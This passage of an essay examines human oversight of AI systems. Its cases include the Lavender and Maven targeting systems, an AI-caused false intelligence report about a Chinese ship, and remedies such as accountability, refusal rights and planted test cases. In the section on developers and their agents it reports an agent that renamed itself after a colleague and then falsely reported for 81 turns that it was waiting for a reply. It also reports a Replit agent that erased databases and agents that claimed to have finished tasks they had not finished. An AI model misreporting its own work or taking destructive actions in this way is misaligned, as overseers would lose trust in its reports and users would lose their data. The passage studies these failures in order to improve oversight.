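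However, the helper and the other person faced the same threat, like soldiers in one squad. An overseer in danger often has to show concern for a stranger who might be the source of the threat. Vieira's participants knew who needed help and only had to decide whether to give it. They could not mistake a child for an attacker, which is the error defenders of remote supervision expect frightened people to make.

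## How overseers have acted in targeting and in software work

Accounts of real work cover how people oversee machines for weeks or months when their decisions can kill someone or destroy a company's data, which experiments with simulated drones cannot. But several conditions change together in wars and offices, so causes are harder to isolate than in an experiment that varies one condition at a time. The people who know most about a mistake also often have reasons to keep quiet.

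### Lavender in Gaza

Israel went to war in Gaza after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on October 7, 2023. For *‘Lavender’* (2024), the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and helped produce targets with AI. They described software called Lavender, which marked people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four of them said it had marked about 37,000 people.

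By their account, a strike on a suspected junior militant in the first weeks of the war went roughly as follows:

1. Lavender compared surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known militants, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.
2. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.
3. An officer checked that the target was a man, for example by listening to his voice.
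4. Tracking software alerted a targeting officer when the man entered his family's home.
5. Officers compared the number of civilians likely to die with a fixed limit, which one source put at 15 and another at 20.
6. The air force bombed the house with an unguided bomb.

The army assumed that the militants' military wings included no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that he spent about 20 seconds checking that each person was a man, and did dozens of these checks a day. He thought he had "zero added value as a human" except as a stamp of approval.

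Checking that the target was male could not catch the mistakes B. considered most common. A militant might give his phone to a son or an older brother, and the software would then lead the army to the wrong person, who would pass the check because he was also male.

Officers had checked more thoroughly at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. B. said that officers lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets, so the error rate may have been higher than 10 percent on some days. With the lower threshold, the software sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers.

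### What the Israeli military denies

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) says it is "completely false" that Lavender selects targets autonomously. It describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. Under its procedures, an analyst must examine the evidence independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then weighs the expected civilian deaths in that case and decides whether to strike. In a statement to the *Guardian*, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

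The two accounts could conflict partly because officers broke a rule that required them to examine the evidence. But Abraham's sources said that the army itself had stopped requiring the examination, so the accounts cannot both be entirely true.

Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture that is evidence against the denial about prediction. In it, the head of an Israeli military intelligence centre for data science and AI described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. Staff rank the results and choose a threshold. The speaker stressed that people make the final decisions. His example came from an operation in 2021, so the lecture cannot show how officers used Lavender two years later.

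Noah Sylvia, a military analyst, notes in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. According to Dawn, White House spokesman John Kirby said in April 2024 that the United States had not verified Abraham's report.

In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says that when he has only testimony for a serious claim, he wants at least three sources and often has four or five. That gives some confidence in the outline of the process. The 20 seconds, however, are B.'s description of his own work, and other officers may have taken longer. Abraham also says that some of his sources were appalled by what they had seen, while others saw nothing wrong with it. Officers who never spoke to a journalist may differ from both groups.

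### Why the check was so short

If B.'s figures are right, a lack of time only partly explains the short checks. Sixty checks of 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, while an officer with an eight-hour shift and no other duties could have spent eight minutes on each target. B. presumably had other duties, but he said the checks were short because the software had been "getting it right" most of the time.

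Automation researchers would predict this. But B.'s superiors had also decided that officers did not need to look further, and sources said the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. An officer who follows such an instruction may still be able to check the output, and may even want to.

B. also remembered superiors shouting at his team to bring more targets. Sylvia attributes the hurried review to automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and tired analysts.

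The army's tolerance for civilian deaths probably mattered more than the quality of the identity check. One officer imagined a house with a Hamas operative and ten civilians inside. If the air force bombed ten such houses, killing everyone in them, and Lavender was wrong about one of the ten men, the strikes would kill 101 civilians, including that man. A perfect identity check would prevent one strike and save 11 of those civilians, while a limit of five civilian deaths per strike would prevent all ten strikes. According to B., the army lowered the limit to five for a time, which made it very hard to attack men whose whole families were at home, and then raised it again.

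The same tolerance makes checking seem less worthwhile. One source argued that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time, and that the army should accept the errors and the civilian deaths. This differs from moral hazard because the organisation itself gave the harm little weight, so even an officer who fully shared its priorities would have checked very little.

Personal safety explains the change less well. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence staff cross-checked the evidence that a person was a senior militant and found out where he lived and when he was at home. They were presumably about as safe as B. In this war, the source who would not spend time on junior militants still thought it worth verifying a senior commander. People in similar posts checked carefully or hardly at all, depending on the policy and the target's rank. Safety cannot explain the new policy,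 though it may have made the policy easier to go along with.

Distance did not spare the officers grief and anger, though some defenders of remote supervision hope it will. B. said that everyone in his unit had lost people on October 7. He trusted statistics more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, which is close to Arkin's argument for machines. But he added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." If he was right, the software removed some hesitation as well as rage.

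Several of the officers did notice moral problems. One was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill a low-ranking fighter, and called such men "garbage targets", but he took part anyway. Another added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and only later thought of it as a serious decision. The first officer saw the moral problem, but he also needed a reason to believe that objecting would change anything, or the courage to object without one.

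Officers also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Sylvia mentions a claim in Abraham's report that the army stopped doing damage assessments after strikes on junior militants. If so, an officer who approved the wrong man would probably never have found out, and hundreds of approvals would not have made him any better at judging targets.

The army's own logs, if they survive and record how long each review took, could separate most of these causes.

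| Possible cause of short checks | Comparison that the logs might allow |
|---|---|
| Volume | The same officer's review times on busy and quiet days |
| Orders | Reviews before and after the army stopped requiring officers to examine the evidence |
| Tolerance for civilian deaths | Reviews before the limit fell to five, while it stood there, and after it rose |
| Deference to the software | Targets that Lavender proposed and similar ones that analysts found themselves |
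| Personal safety | None, if the officers were equally safe throughout |

### Maven and the school in Minab

Targeting officers in the American war with Iran in 2026 also used software that proposed targets, the Maven Smart System. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the system contributed to an opening barrage against 1,000 targets in a day.

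One of those 1,000 was an elementary school in the town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating attributes it to data that was probably out of date, and says Maven's role is still in question. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the software so it re-examines the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. The figure is the number of seconds in a day divided by a thousand. It does not measure how long anyone looked at the school, though it is easily mistaken for a measurement beside B.'s 20 seconds. The calculation assumes that one team made every decision in turn. Fifty teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes for each target, and staff may have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

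More time would not necessarily have saved it. If the file described a military building and had no date, a reviewer could have studied it for an hour and still agreed. If a recent satellite image was available and nobody opened it, the reviewer's haste or trust in the system would matter a great deal. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Palantir's change addresses stale data, but it would not stop a reviewer from approving whatever appears on the screen.

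After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, a review established what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed. War on the Rocks warns that nobody can reconstruct a mistake this way if an AI system identifies the target through reasoning that people cannot follow. It would then be hard to blame the analyst for the mistake, and hard for the analyst to learn from it.

Maven's reviewers met at least one of the four conditions, because a machine had done much of the judging before they saw a target. They were probably also far from Iran and out of danger. The school's destruction therefore fits almost every position in the debate. It most clearly supports a point Vallor and the automation researchers agree on, that a person's approval protects nobody if they cannot tell when the recommendation is wrong.

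### A false report about a Chinese ship

People did catch another mistake in the same war, which CNN reported on September 18, 2026. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), The Straits Times' summary of the story, cites four unnamed sources who said American forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because an intelligence report claimed it was carrying components for nuclear weapons.

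Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes how an analyst at a special operations command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put this conclusion into the standard intelligence report format, and circulated the report. Military aircraft were already in the air, and an armed team was preparing to board the ship.

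Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. CNN's sources did not name these officials. Keating says that CNN's story leaves unclear how the error came to light, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it was found through a routine check or because one person was suspicious. According to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*, neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command that had supplied the manifest information responded to CNN.

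Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's conclusion, better than it fits the officials who planned the boarding. The officials trusted what looked like a colleague's work and seem not to have known that a chatbot had reached the conclusion. Training them to be wary of AI would not have helped unless someone had told them that AI was involved.

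Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where data comes from.

The boarding team were the Americans in most danger, but they were badly placed to discover the mistake, because however alert they were, they had no way to examine an intercept or a manifest from a boat. The officials who did discover it were probably in an office. Access to the report and a reason to reread it gave them an advantage, and a defender of remote supervision could fairly cite them as people who used the chance to look again.

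But the episode is weak evidence that such checks usually work. The checks here came very late, and we can't tell from one near miss how many other false reports nobody reread. Officials familiar with the government's AI tools told CNN that there is no single standard for checking what those tools produce. One source familiar with military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how a person in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

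### Crews under fire in Ukraine

Overseers' safety seems to have varied little in Gaza and Iran, but it varies a great deal in Ukraine. The Cipher Brief reports that many drone crews there work within reach of Russian units that hunt them, and that a wounded operator may wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation. Other operators already work from safety. In late 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from protected places and reloaded them every two days.

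If the government moves its drone pilots off the battlefield as planned, the same people may do much the same job first in danger and then in safety. Sparrow would expect the pilots to gradually lose some of the virtues that restrain soldiers once they are safe. If Arkin is right about fear, they should fire fewer wrongful shots.

The Cipher Brief's article treats Ukraine as a test of theories about human control, but its evidence is about losses, shortages of soldiers, and the volume and speed of targets. It does not compare how well crews judge in danger and in safety. The losses are a strong reason to move the surviving crews out of danger, however that affects their judgement.

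Ukraine could compare crews that have moved back from the front with crews still there if its brigades moved their crews at different times. Researchers would collect video of strikes, including those called off, from every brigade. Reviewers who did not know where each crew had worked would count misidentified targets and attempts to surrender that crews ignored. Suppose that serious errors fall from 6 to 4 per 100 strikes among crews that move, and from 6 to 5 among crews that stay. The crews that stayed also improved, perhaps because of better cameras, so the move would account for only one of the two errors per 100 strikes that the relocated crews eliminated.

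Even then, the difference would not be due to safety alone. Relocated crews would also sleep better, might have a slower video link, and would no longer live beside the infantry they protect. The researchers could check whether sleep explains an improvement by comparing crews with similar shifts and rest. The loss of contact with the infantry is harder to separate from safety, because anyone who lives beside front-line troops is also in danger.

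Autonomy is a bigger problem for the comparison, because brigades that move their pilots to the rear may also receive more autonomous drones. If errors rose, Sparrow could attribute them to the pilots no longer being in danger, and Vallor to the pilots making fewer decisions. Researchers would have to compare only crews who kept the same type of drone. They would also need to know how brigades chose whom to move, because a commander who sent the most exhausted pilots to the rear first would make safety look more harmful than it is.

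Too many targets could overwhelm crews both at the front and in Kyiv. The Cipher Brief's article warns that tired analysts and commanders may approve recommendations they can no longer evaluate. If both crews have ten seconds per target, their location may make little difference to the result. A useful study would therefore record how many targets each crew handled and how long it had for each.

### Developers and their agents

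Programmers who supervise AI agents are almost never in physical danger, so software work cannot show how danger affects judgement. It can still be used to test the moral-hazard argument, because programmers often suffer from the errors they miss. For example, a programmer may spend a weekend finding a fault that an agent introduced.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who supervise software agents at work, 12 of them every day. The developers oversaw an agent by configuring it before giving it a task, working out a plan with it, watching it as it ran, and reviewing the result. Much of their care therefore came before the agent had done anything, and counting only the time spent on the final review would miss it.

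The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some found the agent's code hard to review and treated a passed test as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research on patches that passed their tests but did not work.

The 17 people interviewed were experienced and understood the technology better than most overseers do, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their difficulties. But 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were describing their own habits. Interviews can show that people take a shortcut, but not how many defects they miss because of it.

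In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed the defects directly in three studies with 12 participants each. The agent browsed the web rather than writing software. In the first study, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once, and the researchers checked the results of every attempt except those that timed out or failed for technical reasons.

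| Task for the agent | Attempts completed wrongly |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the one failure on the pizza task, a participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the shopping cart held only two. In most of the failures on the recipe task, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible on the screen. Someone who already knew the site might have noticed, but the agent was meant mainly to save people from reading the site.

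Eight of the 12 users said they would like to leave the agent running and do something else. When they came back, they found the long record of its steps tiring to read. Bainbridge's plant operators arrived early to get a feel for the process before they had to control it, but these users would have had to reconstruct from a log what they had not watched.

Participants also often changed their idea of a correct answer as the agent worked, and one noticed an error and decided that it was acceptable. That may have been sensible for a list of recipes, but an overseer who did the same with a list of targets would be lowering the standard to fit the output.

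For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, although a study of only 12 people could have missed a moderate gain. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right. Across these studies, people who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A display that makes people more confident without making them more accurate could make them less likely to check again.

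Reading an agent's log more closely can help only if the log contains some sign of the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the log contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. So in roughly 63 percent of the failures, the log contained evidence that no agent acted on but a person might have noticed.

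An agent in a simulated company had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who read the log from the beginning could have seen the problem early, but someone who checked only near the end would have seen an agent waiting for a reply, which looks normal.

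The 63 percent is an upper estimate of what such reading could achieve. The AI model that did the annotation knew that every run had failed. A user does not know that, and has to decide while the agent is still working which of many odd details deserves attention. Errors also typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run, so a user who reviews only the final answer is checking long after the error occurred.

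### When overseers pay for their own mistakes

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests, but Anthropic cannot tell from that rate alone how many such errors they let through. Users refuse 30 of every 1,000 requests. If ten of those 1,000 were dangerous, the 30 refusals might include all ten or none of them. Anthropic would also have to know which requests were dangerous.

Some developers miss defects even when they would suffer for them, which suggests that shifting the harm onto other people is not the only reason for poor checking. This does not refute the moral-hazard argument, because a developer rarely bears all the consequences. A developer loses an afternoon to a crash during testing, but may have changed jobs by the time a leak of customers' data comes to light.

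Some of what looks like carelessness may also be a reasonable choice. If a change is easy to reverse and the agent is usually right, a developer may do better to run the code and see what breaks than to read every line, as with the very reliable system in the worked example. This is no longer reasonable when an error is permanent or doesn't show up when the code runs. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent made by the company Replit that erased databases, which later testing can't restore if there is no copy.

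Treating tests as guarantees fits the moral-hazard argument better. Colleagues can see whether a developer's code passes its tests, but they cannot easily see how carefully the developer read it. Someone who wanted to look diligent with the least effort would concentrate on the tests. But an honest developer who is short of time might do the same, so the habit alone does not establish the motive.

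The web-browsing studies are less useful here because the participants had little reason to check the agents' work beyond wanting to do well in front of the researchers. The pizza order was only a test task, and a wrong calculation about aquarium passes cost them no money. The results show that people familiar with agents can miss errors in everyday tasks, but the participants might have been more careful with their own money.

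A company could test the moral-hazard argument on its own staff by planting the same silent, reversible defects in agents' changes to code the reviewing developer will have to maintain and to code another team will maintain. The changes should be equally long and difficult, and developers should know both codebases equally well, because people usually understand their own code better, which would itself help them find more defects in it. If developers caught more defects in the code they would have to maintain, responsibility for repairs would be affecting their reviews, and their employer could hold them responsible for the other team's repairs too. If they missed just as many in both, giving them that responsibility would probably achieve little, and the employer would do better to give them fewer changes to review.

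## Institutional practices that protect judgement

The right remedy depends on why overseers miss errors. Accountability might help a developer who skims another team's code, but it would mostly frighten one who has to review 300 changes in a morning.

Researchers have tested few remedies on working overseers. Most of the evidence comes from students in short experiments, from aviation and airport security, and from people who served in drone squadrons.

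### Answering for how a decision was made

An employer that judges overseers only by results rewards luck as well as care. Under process accountability, analysts know beforehand that someone may ask which images they opened and what would have changed their minds. The moral-hazard argument depends on careless checking going unseen, so it is weaker if the analysts' answers show who checked carefully.

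In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with a computer aid that sometimes missed problems or gave wrong instructions. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated battle, using an aid that was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared when the researchers held students accountable.

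Professional pilots responded differently from the students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did better, but this may be because conscientious pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Pilots also answer to their airline and regulator every day, so having to answer to an experimenter may add little. An officer whose army no longer asks for evidence might respond more like the students.

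The benefit also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in simple tasks, where each piece of evidence counts separately, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one piece depends on the others. Asking analysts to explain their reasoning may therefore help them to notice that a satellite image is old more than it helps them to decide whether destroying a bridge justifies four deaths.

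Employers can hold people accountable for both their methods and their results. In a forecasting study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their methods, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for their results. This finding may not apply to many overseers because, unlike forecasters, they never learn what happened.

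*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* reports an experiment in which 40 people managed resources alongside an AI partner. Those who expected to justify their strategy decided more slowly and had lower individual scores. They also shared more with the AI partner, which scored higher, so their own lower scores were not simply a sign of worse judgement.

Accountability can also teach overseers to please whoever they answer to. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people may make worse decisions when they try to anticipate a third party's preferences. The Israeli officer B.'s superiors shouted for more targets, so they were holding him accountable for the wrong thing. It would be safer for overseers to answer to someone who has no quota and whose opinion of the case they do not know. That person should question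 them about a few randomly chosen decisions rather than require a written justification for every case, because overseers would soon start copying and pasting those.

### Refusal, and blame that follows control

An overseer who spots an error must also be able to act on it. Protected refusal means an overseer can stop or delay an action without punishment, provided they honestly explain why. Someone with authority must then settle the matter. Otherwise the same recommendation may return to the queue until a more compliant colleague approves it.

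Some drone crews seem to have had a culture that allowed disagreement. *Avengers in Wrath* (Blair and House, 2017) describes a shouting match in an operations centre over whether a target was valid. Blair, an air force pilot who had flown gunships in Iraq before moving to Predators, argued that it was. At least somebody could argue against him, although a newly trained sensor operator might not have dared to shout at an experienced pilot.

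Permission to refuse is not enough to protect judgement. In Faas and colleagues' drone experiment, participants could reject any action but almost never did, because rejection could not save the drone. Refusal can also harm soldiers who are waiting for help. An employer can find out whether the right to refuse works by recording what happens to refused recommendations and whether the people who refused them later lose promotions or desirable shifts.

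People may also be more willing to report mistakes if they can be asked to explain a mistake without being blamed for it. Baum and colleagues develop this distinction for someone who delegates work to an AI agent. Suppose the research-group leader's agent keeps declining meetings until a student has gone months without supervision. The leader owes the student an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. She might justify the refusals, or admit that her instructions had a gap she could not reasonably have foreseen. She deserves blame only if neither answer is sound.

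A supervisor is at fault if she wrote careless instructions or never read the agent's logs, but the agent's provider is responsible if the agent could not follow clear instructions. The organisation that deploys a system has a separate duty to appoint a competent overseer. This division of responsibility is the opposite of Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which the person with the least control takes the blame.

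The proposal depends on reliable records of what each party did, and a company that keeps the records has a reason to make its own part look good. An overseer may also refuse to explain anything if a lawyer can use it against them in court. Baum and colleagues argue that people ought to assign responsibility as the proposal describes, but they do not test whether doing so makes anyone more careful.

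### Keeping overseers in practice

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. An employer could similarly have overseers decide some cases before they see the machine's recommendation. The airline pilots Casner studied had more trouble with thinking tasks than with handling the aircraft, so overseers should practise the whole decision, including which evidence to look for.

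Having people decide without the machine can be dangerous if the machine is more accurate than they are. Suppose people alone are wrong in 8 percent of cases, and people working with the machine in 1 percent. If they decided a tenth of the cases alone, the overall error rate would rise from 1 to 1.7 percent. An employer can avoid most of these extra errors by revealing the machine's answer before anybody acts and having a colleague examine any disagreement, though this takes extra time.

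Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also keep that answer from anchoring the overseer's judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with designs that made people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than showing explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so employers can expect complaints.

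Rotation gives overseers longer periods of practice. An analyst might review proposed targets for five months, then spend a month investigating targets from scratch. Rotation may also interrupt the gradual lowering of standards in an isolated team, because people come back having worked with colleagues who do things differently. It fails if automation has replaced all of the original work, so the employer would have to reserve some of that work for people, even if a machine could do it more cheaply.

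Simulators can let supervisors practise on cases that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. Vallor doubts that simulators can convey the moral gravity of real decisions. If she is right, they can teach only so much about weighing deaths, but they could still teach a supervisor to recognise a school in an aerial image. The lessons may not transfer to real missions if every simulated one contains a hidden child, because trainees will learn to expect one. Most simulated missions should therefore contain nothing wrong.

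### Moral exercises

Another approach is to practise moral reflection itself. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes a structured group discussion inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions. Crafa and Scantamburlo tried it in three pilot studies between June and December 2024.

| Participants | Length | System discussed |
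|---|---|---|
| 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan | 4 hours | An AI assistant that the company was developing for its staff |
| 20 people at a workshop on AI ethics in Germany | 90 minutes | An AI tutor at an imaginary university |
| 15 students on a course about trustworthy AI in Germany | 90 minutes | A chatbot offering students academic and emotional support |

Participants first wrote down their own thoughts about the system and chose one recommendation that would reduce its risks. They then sat in a circle and took turns reading their recommendations aloud, without comment, while the others took notes. Next, each person chose someone else's recommendation that seemed especially relevant. Only the employees in Milan had time for the last stage, in which small groups discussed the recommendations and agreed on a shortlist.

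The employees enjoyed the exercise, giving it average scores of 4.8 out of 5 for how comfortable they felt and 4.2 for how much it stimulated ethical reflection. They worried that colleagues might talk to one another less once they could ask the assistant. The company used a report of the session in developing the assistant. At the workshop, many participants resorted to stock phrases such as "human in the loop", perhaps because the imaginary tutor did not affect them. One student wanted to put sustainability first, but the group settled on data privacy.

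These results show that people will take part and can raise relevant concerns, but not that anyone oversees an AI system better afterwards. The studies had no comparison groups, and Crafa and Scantamburlo ran the sessions themselves and acknowledge that the effect on participants is difficult to measure. Some employees also worried about speaking in front of people senior to them.

The exercise is more like deciding what rules a system should follow than approving its outputs. Participants spent an hour or more on one system, whereas a supervisor may have seconds for one case. A useful trial would randomly assign half of a team to monthly exercises and compare how often each half noticed a morally important detail in real or simulated cases. The other half should spend the same time discussing something else, because any break from the screen might improve attention.

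### Showing overseers what followed

In 2004 an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men turned out to be a bridegroom's brothers, shooting in celebration. Military Times reports that a congressional commission opened its September 2026 hearing on military AI with this case.

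Ellison hesitated, despite being in danger, because he saw the man's expression. An analyst working from coordinates cannot see anyone's face. An employer can partly make up for this by showing analysts who uses a building and, after a strike, telling them who was inside. Overseers can then learn from their mistakes and are less likely to forget that their decisions affect people.

Overseers can learn most of what a mistake teaches without watching people die. An analyst who mistook a school for a barracks needs to know that it was a school and which clue would have revealed it. Footage of the bodies adds little to that lesson and may cause moral injury. The analyst can still learn much more from a written account of who died than from an accuracy statistic. But to someone who never sees any consequences, the account may come to feel as abstract as the original list of targets.

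Blair and Karen House, a counsellor who worked with Predator and Reaper crews, think drone crews are often psychologically too close to their targets for abstraction to be the main danger. They describe a pilot who waited hours for a man to walk far enough from his child to be killed without harming the child. After the strike, the child went back and began putting the pieces of his father's body together. The pilot asked for another crew to take over.

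Blair and House argue that crews who see a target clearly and watch him for a long time become attached to him, however far away they are. In their account, the danger of moral injury is greatest when crews can see that the target is a person but do not know why he has to die. Learning that he has murdered hostages makes killing him easier to bear, while learning that he is an ordinary soldier fighting for understandable reasons makes it harder.

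They make five main recommendations for drone units:

- tell crews as much as possible about their targets;
- train commanders and crews to reason about moral problems throughout their careers;
- hold a formal debriefing after every shot, with time for sleep and conversation with colleagues;
- give each squadron a trusted counsellor with the security clearance to discuss its missions;
- take whole units out of combat for a period, because crews working from home otherwise never stop being at war.

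Blair and House say the air force had begun to adopt some of these practices. Their evidence is their own experience with the crews, so it can't show how much each practice helps. Giving crews rest and counselling requires more people, and Blair and House warn that commanders should not treat new crews as a surplus for extra missions.

Blair and House's first recommendation could protect crews' feelings but weaken their judgement. A crew that hears only about a target's crimes may be calmer about killing him, even if the man on the screen is someone else. Blair and House want crews to be able to agree with the reasons for a strike, but that agreement means little if the crew has heard only one side. The briefing should therefore include any evidence that the identification is wrong or that civilians are nearby. This evidence may make the strike harder to carry out and the distress afterwards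 worse, but the crew cannot judge the strike properly without it.

Contact with people on the ground can also increase concern for only some of those affected. Drone crews sometimes meet soldiers whose lives they have saved, which probably strengthens their concern for those soldiers but not necessarily for the civilians living nearby. Meeting civilians in a war zone is rarely possible, but similar contact is easier in other fields. For example, an official who reviews an AI system's decisions about welfare payments could spend a day each month with claimants.

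### Investigating civilian harm

Overseers can learn about the consequences of their decisions only if someone investigates them. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm, which included a centre for analysis and training that federal law requires the Pentagon to run. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that staff for this work had been lost or reassigned, that funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

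Analysts could learn from an investigation of the strike on the school in Minab. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016, and the school had its own website. An analyst who learned this might start checking whether part of an old military site was now used for something else. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so outsiders do not know whether anyone made such a check.

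Military Times also reports two proposals from the September hearing. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA wants the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties to state whether AI was involved. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wants the military to review its strikes and measure how often AI-assisted systems identified the right target. Overseers would learn more from the reviews Feldstein proposes, because they would also cover strikes that nobody complained about.

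Investigations are slow and expensive, and they can discourage honesty if their main aim is to find someone to punish. Only overseers who hear about the findings can learn from them, so an army could publish an excellent report on Minab without changing how any of its analysts work.

### Keeping overseers attentive

Caseload limits stop managers from spreading the same hours over more and more cases. The limit has to apply to the system as well as the person. If software produces 500 recommendations a day and people can examine only 200, the other 300 must wait or lapse, or somebody will approve them without looking. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that productivity targets and lack of time turn careful examination into routine acceptance. It also warns that explanations of a system's output may not help if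 checking them takes more effort than doing the task unaided.

A minimum review time can stop the fastest approvals, for example by disabling the approval button for two minutes. But the overseer can wait out the two minutes without reviewing anything. Requiring the overseer to open a recent image or consult a second source would be more effective, since that at least puts the relevant evidence on the screen. A fixed minimum is also unworkable when an interceptor has ten seconds to stop a missile, so people have to make the important decisions before the attack.

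Baum and colleagues recommend a similar approach to AI agents. Before the agent starts, its user writes down the values and limits it should respect and when it must stop and ask. The research leader could forbid her agent to share unpublished work and require it to ask before declining a student's second request for a meeting. She would later check the agent's logs against these instructions and revise the instructions. She would then answer a few important questions each day instead of hundreds of trivial ones.

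Her instructions may omit something important, or the agent may not follow them. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so she can't rely on the agent's own summary. They argue that people should postpone using an agent for a high-risk task until someone can make it follow and record such instructions reliably enough.

Planted test cases measure attention directly. At many airports, software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener presses a button to report it, the software reveals that it was a test. These tests also make weapons less rare for the screener, which matters because people often miss rare things. In an experiment with artificial baggage images, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but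 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

Planted failures can reveal how much people miss when they rely on an automated aid, as in a NASA-funded experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*. Eighty students watched gauges and a map while steering a simulated aircraft. Half of them had an aid that announced when they needed to respond. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while those without it missed 0.18.

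The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, so without the planted failures the researchers would have seen only an improvement.

Planted cases have their own dangers. A screener who suspects a test may treat a real bomb as a test. If an overseer approves a test target, it must never reach anyone who could attack it. If the tests all look alike, staff will learn to recognise them. If managers punish every miss, overseers may start rejecting anything slightly unusual.

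### What the rules require

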